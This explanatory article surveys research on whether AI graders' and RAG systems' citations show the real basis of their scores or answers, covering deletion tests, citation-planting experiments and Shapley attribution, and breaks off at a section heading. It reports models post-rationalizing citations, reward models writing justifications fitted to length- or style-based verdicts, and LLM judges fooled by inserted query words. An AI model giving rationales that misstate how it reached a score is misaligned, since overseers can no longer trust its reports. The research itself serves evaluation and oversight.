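# Do evidence citations from AI graders reveal the real basis of their scores?

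## How AI graders score and cite, and what a faithful citation is

An AI grader is a model that assigns a score, a ranking or a verdict to a text. Developers use AI graders to compare chatbots, to check summaries against their sources and to supply the reward signal that trains other models, because human marking on that scale costs too much. Many graders give reasons by quoting a passage and commenting on it before they state a score. Sometimes the passage is the basis of the score, as readers naturally assume, but a grader can also reach the score another way and then quote a passage that suits it. The output may look the same in both cases.

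### Kinds of grader

The most familiar kind of AI grader is the LLM judge, a large language model prompted or trained to evaluate a text and state its verdict in words. Its prompt usually contains a rubric, a written list of criteria with their points or levels. Hsu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained such judges in *Rate, Explain and Cite (REC)* and print a sample of the output. In the sample, a judge had to rate another model's summary of a customer-support chat for completeness, Yes or No. The judge commented that the summary covered all the key points and, as evidence, copied lines from the chat, including the agent's price of $4.99 per item for gift wrapping. The Yes or No is the score, the copied lines are the cited evidence, and the comment and the lines together are the rationale.

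Longer rubrics need a rule for combining the verdicts on separate criteria. In the reference set-up in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the judge answers True or False for each criterion separately. The score is the total weight of the criteria marked True, divided by the total of all the positive weights. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, and True for the first and last, a response gets 7/10. This arithmetic ties the total to the verdicts, but it does not tie each verdict to the comment beside it, so what part the evidence played remains an open question for each criterion.

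Reward models are graders that developers use to train other models. A scalar reward model outputs only a number for a response, with no rationale of its own. A generative reward model writes reasons before it states a preference or score. *EnGRICH* (2026) defines its output as a critique comparing two responses, followed by the letter of the better one. When training requires a number, developers can use the model's probability for that letter, as *RRC* (2026) describes. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) combines the two approaches. One model writes out reasoning, and a scalar model reads it along with the responses before outputting its numbers.

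Much of the appeal of a generative reward model is that people can read its reasons. But Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* that the usual training rewards the model only for naming the right winner and doesn't check anything it writes before that. The model can therefore learn to pick winners by length or style and then write criterion-level judgments that agree with the pick. In the paper's experiment, training on outcomes alone raised accuracy on the final preference from 72.75% to 74.93% but lowered accuracy on the individual criteria, measured against references derived from human feedback, from 58.62% to 54.28%. This counts against the view that the stated judgments produced the verdicts, though it doesn't settle any single case.

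### Why the order of writing matters

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each from the prompt and the tokens it has already written. If a grader writes "4" and then a quotation, the written quotation can't have influenced the 4. If the quotation comes first, it is part of the model's input when it computes the score. The quotation may then influence the score, but it doesn't have to, because a model doesn't necessarily use everything in its input.

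Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, tested how much the order of score and reasons matters. They asked four GPT models to rate 25 sets of dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems) and varied the output instructions, including this order. One version of GPT-4 gave a mean of 5.34 with the reasons first and 3.26 with the score first. A later version showed almost no difference, 7.54 against 7.69. For one dialogue set, the researchers also removed some special scoring rules from the prompt, and the gaps shrank. These models are old, and there is no reason to expect a two-point gap from a current one. But the researchers also noted that the first version gave similar reasons in both orders, which is still relevant because it shows that similar reasons can accompany quite different scores.

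Graders that score before explaining are still in everyday use. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) adapts a prompt that asked for the explanation first so that the score comes first. This improved agreement with human annotators and cut the output from 150 tokens per judgment to about 10. Hsu and colleagues also use an output format that puts the answer before the feedback and the citations. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes FLEUR, a method for grading image captions in which the model gives its score and is only then asked "Why?". The prompt in *BoRP* (2026) tells the judge to formulate a rationale and then assign a score based on it, but the required output line starts with the score, so a judge that writes nothing before that line cannot have written out its rationale first.

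Giving the verdict before the critique has decent practical support. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that gave the verdict first, judges that wrote the critique first, and judges that wrote no critique, and used each to train other models. The verdict-first judge gave the best result in 12 of 16 settings. The researchers suggest that a weak judge that writes its critique first may make a mistake there and carry it into the verdict. They also had a separate model check whether each critique supported its verdict, and verdict-first judges were more consistent in seven of eight settings. But a judge that has already given its verdict can fit the critique to it, so agreement is easiest to reach when the verdict comes first, even though the critique then cannot have caused the verdict.

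Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, often hidden from the user, so the order of the visible answer may not match the order in which the model worked. The judge prompt in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) asks only for an integer from 0 to 9, but a reasoning model may have gone through the text passage by passage before giving it. A score printed before its evidence may therefore still be partly based on that evidence, if the model considered it in the hidden reasoning. The visible list of evidence may summarise that reasoning or may be written afresh.

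### Three questions and two causal routes

A citation next to a score raises three questions, and people often answer one of them and think they have answered all three.

- Is the quotation accurate, and does it support the remark attached to it? This is citation correctness, and anyone with the text in hand can check it.
- Did the passage, as it stands in the graded text, move the score? The passage effect is the change in score when someone removes or alters that passage.
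- Did writing the passage down move the score? The written-evidence effect is the change in score when someone alters the grader's own list of evidence and leaves the graded text alone.

The two effects correspond to two causal routes from the text to the score. On the direct route, the text affects the score independently of anything the grader writes before scoring. On the indirect route, the text affects what evidence the grader writes down, and that evidence then affects the score. A grader that writes its score first, with no hidden reasoning, has only the direct route. A grader that writes evidence first has both, and either may influence the score more.

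The three questions can have different answers for the same grader. When Hsu and colleagues had machine-learning experts check several judges on chat summaries, Mistral-7B got 92% of its completeness ratings right, but its citations scored only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with the passages the experts would have cited. A citation can also be incorrect and still affect the score. For example, a grader might note a spelling mistake that the essay does not contain and then mark the essay down because of the note.

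*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) defines faithful citation for question-answering systems, which cite documents rather than passages of a graded text, but the definition carries over well to graders. A citation is faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal impact on the statement. The paper uses "post-rationalization" for when a model already has its answer and then looks for a document to fit. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory and cite a page that agrees, and its output is identical to that of a model that took the answer from the page. A citation can therefore be correct, in that the document supports the statement, but unfaithful because the document did not affect the answer.

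### Plausible and faithful

Much of the vocabulary here comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* trace this sense of "faithful" back to 1985 and ask the field to stop confusing it with "plausible". An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They argue that people should not be the judges of faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it. Human ratings of a rationale measure plausibility, as do comparisons between a model's evidence and evidence that humans marked. By this standard, the criterion-level accuracy in the reward-model experiment above shows whether the judgments were right, but not whether they produced the verdict.

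Explanations can help people work better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would show how the system reached its answer.

In *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that point to their evidence, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) tested a classifier that read reports of clinical trials and inferred what the treatment had done. They ranked the words of each report by the classifier's attention weights, internal numbers that some researchers had treated as a measure of importance. The ranking agreed with human-marked evidence far better than a random ranking did (0.506 against 0.014, on a scale that ends at 1). Yet the top-ranked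 words had almost no effect on the prediction. Deleting them changed it by −0.002 on average, against −0.001 for randomly chosen words. The classifier was not a good one, so perhaps nothing in the text affected it much.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is always shorter than the process it explains, so a determined critic will always find an input where the two diverge. They would rather know how faithful a method is, and on which tasks and inputs. That seems right for graders too. "On this rubric, deleting the cited sentence changes the score no more than deleting any other" is a stronger and more precise finding than "this grader's citations are unfaithful".

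### Measuring the two effects

The benchmark also supplied two standard measures. Let f be the grader, x the text and C the cited part of it. Then:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without C)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(C alone)

In the original version, f is the probability a classifier gives to its own predicted label. High comprehensiveness means this probability fell when the cited words were removed, so those words mattered. Sufficiency near zero means the cited words alone were enough to get the same prediction. Negative comprehensiveness means the probability rose when the cited words were removed, which suggests they were not the real reasons for the prediction.

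That last reading needs care when f is a score, because the sign of comprehensiveness for a faithful citation depends on whether the grader cites the sentence as a merit or a fault. Deleting a sentence cited as a merit should lower the score and give a positive value, while deleting one cited as a fault should raise the score and give a negative value.

How the score is read off the model also matters. Suppose a grader gives probability 0.7 to a score of 4 and 0.3 to a score of 3. The printed score is 4 and the expected score is 3.7. If deleting a passage shifts the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, the printed score is still 4, but the expected score falls to 3.55. The rule for extracting the score can therefore affect whether an effect shows up, and *JudgeMoE* (2026) recommends that anyone reporting an LLM judge's results state both this rule and the score range. According to *RRC*, the probabilities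 of the verdict tokens often collapse once a generative reward model reasons explicitly, which makes them a poor measure of degree. In that case, an experimenter would do better to run the grader many times and average the scores.

Deletion tests can also miss evidence that mattered, because they assume that the parts of a text contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg point out this assumption but do not endorse it. If two sentences make the same point, deleting either one may leave the score unchanged, even though the point mattered a good deal.

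For the indirect route the experimenter leaves x alone and edits the list. Write E for the evidence that the grader wrote and E′ for the altered version. The experimenter then draws a new score:

s′ ~ p(s | x, E′)

Here s′ is a fresh score from the same grader, given the same text and the altered list. The written-evidence effect is the average difference between s′ and scores drawn with the original list E. *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?* (Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek, 2025) sets up the test in this form. Each entry in its lists has a quoted span, a comment and a severity from 1 to 5, and one of its edits adds 1 to every severity. If the score is based on the listed errors, the new score should be lower.

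Not everyone would put it that way. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, give a formal condition for a faithful explanation e of a judge's ranking r, where X stands for the evidence in the texts:

Pr(r | X, e) = Pr(r | X)

The equation means that someone who knows the evidence in the texts should learn nothing more about the ranking from the explanation. Terentowicz and colleagues instead hold that changing the explanation should matter even when the text is fixed. The two views differ partly in which failures they aim to detect. The equation can expose a judge that relies on something outside the texts, such as a label naming the author, and the paper that presents the equation goes on to test for that. It cannot expose a judge that ranks by one feature of the texts and names another, because the equation holds for any explanation if the texts alone determine the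 ranking. Editing the evidence list can also miss an influence on the score. If a grader scores before listing its evidence, the written-evidence effect is zero by construction, but the cited passage may still have affected the score directly.

If an experimenter deletes a sentence from the text and reruns an evidence-first grader from scratch, the grader can no longer quote that sentence either. The change in score therefore combines the sentence's direct effect with its effect through the evidence list. To isolate the direct effect, the experimenter has to delete the sentence but keep the old evidence list.

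### An invented example

In this invented example, a pupil writes an essay of 24 sentences in favour of bicycle lanes. The rubric runs from 0 to 6. An essay with a clear position gets a 3 if its support is only general and a 4 if it has at least one piece of specific evidence. The grader has no hidden reasoning and writes its evidence before its score. It quotes one sentence, "After Mill Street got its lane, injuries there fell from 14 a year to 5", remarks that the essay offers specific evidence, and gives a 4. The quotation is accurate and supports the remark, so the citation is correct. An experimenter then changes one thing at a time, runs the grader 50 times for each change and averages the scores. The columns show three possible sets of results.

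| What the experimenter does | Causal citation | Post-rationalized citation | Correct citation that played no part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the essay as written | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Deletes the cited sentence | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Deletes an uncited sentence of the same length | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Keeps the essay, changes the list to "only general claims" | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Deletes eight filler sentences, keeps the cited one | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
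| Looks at what the grader quotes after the filler is gone | The Mill Street sentence | Another sentence, as a fault | The Mill Street sentence |

In the causal column, comprehensiveness is 4.0 − 3.0 = 1.0, which is the one rubric step the sentence was supposed to add, while an ordinary sentence of the same length adds nothing to the score. Editing the list lowers the score by 0.8, so the written note also affects the score. If editing the list had not changed the score, the citation would still be faithful in the most important sense, because the sentence in the essay affected the score even if the grader didn't need to write it down.

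The scores in the other two columns are identical to each other throughout. Comprehensiveness is 0.1, no more than for any other sentence, and rewriting the list does not change the score. The score depends on length, and removing the filler lowers it by 0.8. The two graders differ in the evidence they cite after that drop. The post-rationalizing grader changes its evidence to fit the lower score, quoting a fault even though the Mill Street sentence is still there and still specific. The grader in the last column still quotes Mill Street approvingly beside the lower score. Its remark is true of the essay, but the remark and the score have no effect on each other.

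Sufficiency is not much use here. Given only the Mill Street sentence, any of these graders would probably award about 1 out of 6, because one sentence is not an essay. Sufficiency would then be 3.0 in every column. It works better on a narrow criterion. If the grader only had to mark whether the text contains specific evidence, 1 for yes and 0 for no, the full essay and the single sentence should both get a 1, and sufficiency would be 0.

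## Tests of citations in question-answering systems

Research on whether a model used the source it cites began with question-answering systems. These systems search a collection of documents and give the best matches to a language model, which answers with citations. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In December 2024 Wallat and colleagues, who had distinguished faithful citations from merely correct ones, designed an experiment to test for faithfulness.

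They started from two conditions that a faithful citation should meet. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its answer or reach the same answer some other way. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too. They tested only the second condition. A model that keeps its answer after the cited document changes may have switched to another source, which the output doesn't show.

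### Planting the answer in the wrong document

The model was Command R+ (104 billion parameters), which Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The researchers gave it 1,444 real user questions from the Natural Questions dataset, each with five short Wikipedia passages. Cohere's prompt makes the model pick the relevant passages, pick the ones to cite, write an answer without citations, and then write the answer again with citations. Even before any tampering, 522 of 1,430 answers cited fewer passages than the model had just picked for citing.

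One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The model answered Carl Weathers and cited passages 1 and 2. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, included it with the other five passages and asked again. The model gave the same answer and cited the same two passages, but also cited the one about Nixon.

The researchers repeated this with three kinds of passage and discarded every case in which the original statement did not reappear. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, gives the counts.

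| Passage that received the planted words | Cases | Statement came back | Model cited the planted passage for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated passage from another search | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Passage the model had marked relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The well-known figure of "up to 57%" is in the middle row. It is the share of tampered cases, among those where the answer stayed the same, in which Command R+ cited a passage because of a few pasted words. The abstract gives it as a share of citations, which is easy to misread, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats it as the share of post-rationalized citations in current systems. The experiment can't measure that share, because ordinary documents don't have the model's own answer pasted into them. It also doesn't show that the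 model answered from memory. In the *Rocky* example, the model still cited the two original passages, and its answer may well have come from them.

The experiment shows that Command R+ often cites a passage because it contains the right words, provided the passage is roughly on topic. Such a citation is poor evidence of where the answer came from, even when it happens to point to the right passage.

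The researchers also checked whether the planted passages could have produced the answers. For the 273 cases in the middle row, they ran the model with the planted passage alone, and it reproduced the statement 57 times. With all the originally cited passages, it did so 111 times. Most planted passages therefore probably did not contain the claim. Genuine sources should have reproduced the statement more often than 111 times, however, and the researchers suggest that the model's output is unstable or that some of the original citations were unfaithful too. If the pasted name served as a hint in the 57 cases, the planted passage did influence the answer, and citing it was not entirely wrong.

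van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found some support for the word-matching explanation inside a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, where the decision to add a citation depended heavily on the same name appearing in both question and document.

### A control for the planting test

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, rebuilt the test in September 2026 and objected that it had no control. Some models might cite the altered passage even without the planted words, and a raw rate attributes all those citations to the planting. They therefore ran each case with and without the planted words and subtracted:

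attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted)

The main measure used a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited. Its control rate is zero by construction because the model always chose its most probable next token. Removing the planted words therefore restores the original prompt and the original answer, which did not cite that passage. For an unrelated passage swapped in from another question, the researchers had to measure the control rate, and the models cited the passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

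The control made the most difference for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. When Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation anywhere in the new answer, the rate without the planted words was 100%, because they had selected passages that the model was already citing. Planting the words lowered the rate to between 79% and 90%, which could have been mistaken for widespread post-rationalization without the control. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, the attributable rate was 11 to 20 percentage points.

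This doesn't overturn the earlier results. Wallat and colleagues also counted only citations for the planted statement, so their 55% does not have this flaw. If their model's output was repeatable, the logic that makes the control zero for uncited passages should also apply to their 57%. The control adds a reason to believe the planted words caused the citations.

### One citation in seven, before and after training

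Khan and Bhuyan used the test to find out whether training a model to give correct answers also improves its citations. They compared a baseline, the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other groups had trained from that model. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program gives a reward when the final answer matches a reference. R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search, but none of the three was rewarded for citing the right passage.

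Every model got the same five passages per question and had to end each sentence with exactly one citation. The researchers copied four consecutive words from a cited sentence into an uncited passage. In one case, the baseline correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the citation moved to that summary, even though the article on Ledger was still among the passages.

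The table gives the percentage of cited sentences whose citation followed the planted words. The first three datasets use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web text.

| Dataset | Baseline | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

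Their headline rate of roughly one unfaithful citation in seven matches the results on Natural Questions and HAGRID. The baseline's rate is closer to one in eleven on QAMPARI and one in thirty-five on RAGTruth. Like the 57% figure, these rates were measured under tampering.

Training on correct answers did not lower the rate. Search-R1 and ReSearch had rates on both sides of the baseline. R-Search had a higher rate on all four datasets, though the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth (3.0 points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 4.8). The study could reliably detect changes of about seven points, so it might have missed a smaller improvement. For example, the data are consistent with a fall from 14% to 8% for Search-R1 on Natural Questions.

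The tests also differed from the agents' training, in which they had learned to search over several turns. Here they had to answer at once from passages they had not chosen. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the baseline. An agent doing its own searching might cite differently.

Still, this result is to be expected, because the reward doesn't penalize an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage. Some newer training methods reward citations too. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) proposes doing so because agents can reach correct answers through shortcuts or lucky guesses. In *DR Tulu* (2025), an LLM judge gives each claim 1, 0.5 or 0 points depending on whether the cited text supports it fully, partially or not at all. This should discourage citing a cartoon for a fact about Heath Ledger, but it rewards citation correctness rather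 than faithfulness.

Automatic checks of whether a cited passage supports a claim can also be unreliable. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) found that the best scorer on one dataset did no better than chance on another. Khan and Bhuyan suggest using their test during training, by planting words in an uncited passage and penalising the model if it then cites that passage.

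### Why 57% and one in seven differ

The control does not explain the gap, because it does not reduce the main measure. Part of the gap comes from the choice of denominator. Wallat and colleagues divided by only the 476 cases in which the statement reappeared, whereas Khan and Bhuyan divided by all of theirs. Dividing Wallat and colleagues' 273 citations by all 702 cases gives 39%. Khan and Bhuyan had a good reason not to filter, because the four words appeared in 60–74% of answers even when nothing was planted, so their presence is weak evidence that planting had an effect.

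The citation format probably matters more. Command R+ could cite any number of passages and averaged about three per statement, so it could add the planted passage without dropping a genuine source. The Qwen models had one citation per sentence, so the planted passage had to replace the original. The planted words also differed. Command R+ marks the exact words it is citing, often a name that is itself the answer, while Khan and Bhuyan used the four consecutive words with the most letters, which might not include the answer. The studies also used different models and prompts, and neither varied these factors one at a time.

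*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) provides newer evidence on citations that nobody has tampered with. The study tested models on facts that had changed after their training, such as who runs PayPal, and counted a citation as unfaithful if the cited page contradicted the answer. The rate was 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna with its normal web search, and between 1.0% and 9.4% across seven model set-ups that all received the same search results. This is a narrower kind of failure, because it excludes every case in which the model answers from memory and cites a page that agrees.

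In the same study, Luna answered about 92% of the open questions correctly with search but only 23% without it, so most of its correct answers must have come from the search results, though not necessarily from the pages it cited.

### What carries over to graders

A grader usually cites the text it is grading, so it can pick the wrong passage but rarely the wrong document. That difference is easier to accommodate than the difference between a score and an answer. An answer such as the name Carl Weathers can come from one sentence, whereas a score of 4 out of 6 sums up the essay's position, evidence, structure and much else. A quoted sentence may be only one of twenty that affected the score, in which case the citation is faithful but incomplete. An unchanged score also means less than an unchanged answer, because the reasons for a score can change while the score stays the same.

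Memory matters less for most graders than for question-answering systems, because a model may already know a fact such as the capital of Germany but can't know the quality of an essay it has never seen. A grader that post-rationalizes would more likely start from a general impression, perhaps of length or fluency, and then look for a quotation to support it. Grading factual answers is the exception. *Task Matters* (2025) describes cases in which GPT-4o, acting as a judge, relied more on its own knowledge than on the reference answer it was given, and *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) focuses on such conflicts.

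Much of the planting test could be repeated with an AI grader. In the invented essay on bicycle lanes, the grader quotes the sentence about injuries on Mill Street. An experimenter could copy "injuries there fell from" onto the end of a sentence about the colour of the lane markings, leave the Mill Street sentence unchanged and have the grader mark the essay again, allowing one quotation per criterion. If the grader now quotes the sentence about lane markings as its specific evidence, it is choosing quotations by their wording.

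The control would need more work for essay grading than for question answering. Stray words make an essay slightly worse, so the essay with the planted words should be compared with one that has four unrelated words in the same place. If the grader's output varies from run to run, its quotations may change even when nothing is planted, so the experimenter has to measure how often this happens. Swapping in a passage from another essay would work badly, because irrelevant material is a real fault that a grader should mark down.

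Even a clear result would show only how the grader picks its quotation. The Mill Street sentence might have raised the score by a full point even if the grader found its quotation afterwards by matching words.

Two studies of search evaluation have run part of such a test, but on scores rather than citations. In both, LLM judges rated how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, inserted the query into passages of random words. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of these passages the top rating, while the newer GPT-4o was largely unaffected. Command R+ was the only large model that also did badly when the researchers began the passage with a sentence claiming that it contained the exact answer.

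In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how wording and meaning separately affect the ratings given by four small open models. They took passages that both people and the judge had rated irrelevant and added one sentence at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", the sentence was either the query, a remark that listed the query's words, or a real answer that avoided those words ("These orange cyprinids continue to increase in size..."). When the query was added, Gemma-3-4B gave most of the irrelevant passages the top rating, though Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B were fairly resistant. When the real answer was added, most of the models gave a 1 or a 2 and rarely a 3.

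## Removing the cited passages and scoring again

The most direct test of a citation is to delete the cited passage from the graded text and have the grader score the rest. This measures the passage effect. The results are easy to misread because deleting a passage changes more about the text than the evidence it contains.

### The test step by step

1. Score the complete text, several times if the grader's output varies between runs.
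2. Collect the passages that the grader cites for its score.
3. Delete those passages and leave everything else alone.
4. Score the shortened text with the same prompt and settings.
5. Go back to the complete text, delete randomly chosen passages of the same total length, and score that version too.

The drop between steps 1 and 4 is the comprehensiveness measure from the first section. Step 5 shows how much of the drop any deletion would have caused. Suppose an essay gets 4.0 when complete, 3.5 without the cited passages and 3.6 without the random ones. The cited passages then account for only about 0.1 points of the 0.5-point drop.

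When a grader cites both merits and faults, the drops in score from deleting merits can cancel the rises from deleting faults, leaving an average change near zero even if every cited passage mattered. An experimenter can analyze merits and faults separately or average the absolute changes. Averaging absolute changes also counts random fluctuation as an effect, which makes the comparison with random deletions even more important.

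### Ten sentences from a maths lesson

Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, ran this test on transcripts of elementary mathematics lessons, cut into 15-minute segments. An expert observer had rated the quality of the teacher's feedback to students in each segment from 1 to 7. The researchers used 1,230 segments for testing.

They compared two kinds of grader. Eight were small language models such as BERT, trained on 4,775 other segments to output a number. Nine were open-weight LLMs with up to 235 billion parameters, prompted with a description of the criterion and seven sample transcripts.

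The small models can't name sentences, so the researchers chose ten per segment with SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values. Imagine adding the sentences of a transcript one at a time, in some order, and noting how much each addition changes the score. The Shapley value of sentence i is its average change over all possible orders:

φ(i) = average over orders of [ f(sentences before i, plus i) − f(sentences before i) ]

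Here f is the grader's score. An exact calculation needs a score for every subset, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes for sets of retrieved documents. A transcript of 100 sentences has about 10³⁰ subsets, so SHAP has to approximate.

The researchers asked each LLM for the ten sentences that had most influenced its score, starting with the most influential. They deleted the ten in that order and had the same model score the transcript again after each deletion. For six of the models, they also deleted random sentences of matching length. The table gives the total fall in score after ten deletions (the paper's average per deletion, multiplied by ten), so a negative number means the score rose. The last column gives the standard deviation of the model's scores across segments.

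| Grader | Who chose the sentences | Fall, chosen sentences | Fall, random sentences | Spread of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 235B | The model itself | 0.39 | −0.04 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The model itself | 0.17 | −0.08 | 1.60 |
| Mistral Small | The model itself | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

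Except for Mistral Small, the LLMs in the table picked sentences that affected their scores more than random ones did. But the effects were small. Even Qwen3 235B lowered its score by only 0.39 points on a seven-point scale when all ten sentences it picked were removed.

Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful than the LLMs' own choices, but the raw drops in score don't show this. Ten deletions lowered scores by an average of 0.18 points for the small models and 0.17 for the LLMs, and an LLM had the largest drop. The case for SHAP looks stronger when each drop is compared with the spread of that model's scores. BERT large's scores hardly vary, so its drop of 0.33 is most of a standard deviation, while Qwen's 0.39 is about a third of one and Llama's 0.17 about a tenth.

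The order of the deletions also favours SHAP. BERT large lost 0.08 points with the first deletion and less with each later one, as expected if the sentences are ranked from most to least influential. Qwen lost 0.03 with the first and 0.14 with the tenth. For five of the nine LLMs, deleting the top-ranked sentence raised the average score slightly. Some of these increases may be legitimate, since the prompt also asked for sentences that showed a lack of good feedback, and deleting those should raise the score.

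The researchers then deleted the sentences the LLMs had cited and had the small models score what was left. The results barely changed. BERT large fell by about 0.02, less than it had when random sentences were deleted. This is unsurprising, since the LLMs' lists and the small models' lists shared only one or two sentences in ten. It also doesn't show whether the sentences an LLM cites are the real basis for that LLM's own scores.

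Deleting the SHAP sentences lowered Qwen's average score by 1.28 to 1.44 points, depending on which small model had supplied the list. Much of the drop came with the first deletion. Results for the other two LLMs were mixed. Llama's score fell by 0.10 and 0.13 with two of the lists but rose by 0.57 with the third, and Mistral Small showed the same pattern with smaller changes. The researchers took the initial change as a sign that SHAP finds sentences that affect LLMs' scores too.

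The Qwen figure is hard to trust. Qwen's average score on complete transcripts was 2.80, so a fall of 1.4 would put it close to the minimum of 1 after removing only a few sentences from 15 minutes of teaching. The small models' average scores were around 4.1, about 1.3 above Qwen's. If the calculation used the small model's score as the baseline instead of Qwen's own, it would show a fall of about this size even if removing the sentences had no effect. This explanation only partly fits the results for Llama and Mistral Small, so it remains a suspicion. Deleting one random sentence in the same set-up would show whether it is correct.

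Two features of the design limit what the study can show about graders' citations. The LLMs had to begin their answer with the rating, and they named their ten sentences in response to a separate prompt. That prompt showed them the transcript and the score and asked what had influenced the score, but it described the score as "annotated by an expert" rather than as the LLM's own. A grader that quotes its evidence in the same answer as the score, especially before the score, might do better or worse.

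The other problem is that the researchers computed SHAP values only for the small models and collected named sentences only from the LLMs, so any difference between the two methods could come from the difference between the models. SHAP also has an advantage in the deletion test, because it estimates how the score changes when sentences are added or removed, which is close to what the test measures.

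None of the graders was very accurate, either. The best small model missed the expert's rating by 0.96 points on average, the same as a program that always answers with the median. The best LLM missed by 1.02. Perhaps removing ten sentences, whichever they were, would not have changed these scores much.

### When two passages each suffice

A teacher who asks thirty good questions in fifteen minutes will look much the same after ten of them are removed. This redundancy problem affects single deletions most.

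Suppose the invented essay on bicycle lanes has a second piece of specific evidence besides its sentence about injuries on Mill Street: "On Station Road, cycling rose by 40% in the year after the lane opened." The grader gives a 4 if the essay has at least one piece of specific evidence and a 3 if it has none. It cites both sentences.

| Version of the essay | Score | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4 | |
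| Without the Mill Street sentence | 4 | 0 |
| Without the Station Road sentence | 4 | 0 |
| Without either | 3 | 1 |

An experimenter who deletes one sentence at a time will find that neither deletion changes the score and may call both citations unfaithful, although the score of 4 depended entirely on them. Shapley values handle this better. In half of the possible orders, the Mill Street sentence comes before the other one and adds a point, and in the other half it adds nothing, so its value is 0.5. The Station Road sentence also gets 0.5, and the two add up to the full point. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of AI agents where each agent has a clone, so removing any one agent changes nothing because its clone does the same work.

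Deleting one passage at a time can also overstate how much the passages affect the score. If the rubric required two pieces of evidence for a 4, deleting either sentence would lower the score by a full point. Adding the two drops would then credit two points to passages that together were worth one.

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much redundancy matters when models answer questions about long documents. One question asks what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The benchmark's official source is a chart on page 7, but the same 92% also appears in the text of that page and in a chart and a sentence on page 34. For questions like this one that a model had answered correctly, the researchers masked the official source in one run and every copy they had found in another.

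GPT-6.1 Sol still got 94% of these questions right with the official source masked, but only 53% with all the copies masked. Across the four models tested, 41–56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the official source was masked but became wrong when every copy was masked. Masking only one place would have made all of those answers look independent of the evidence. The samples were small (25 to 32 questions per model), but the effect is large.

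For graders, the remedy is to delete passages in groups. The experimenter removes everything in the essay that could satisfy the same criterion, whether or not the grader cited it, and compares the new score with the score after a random deletion of the same size. This shows whether the score depended on that kind of evidence, but not which of two sentences that satisfy the criterion the grader relied on. Yuan and colleagues likewise point out that if a document states a fact in two places, no combination of maskings reveals which one the model read.

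### Shortened and unnatural text

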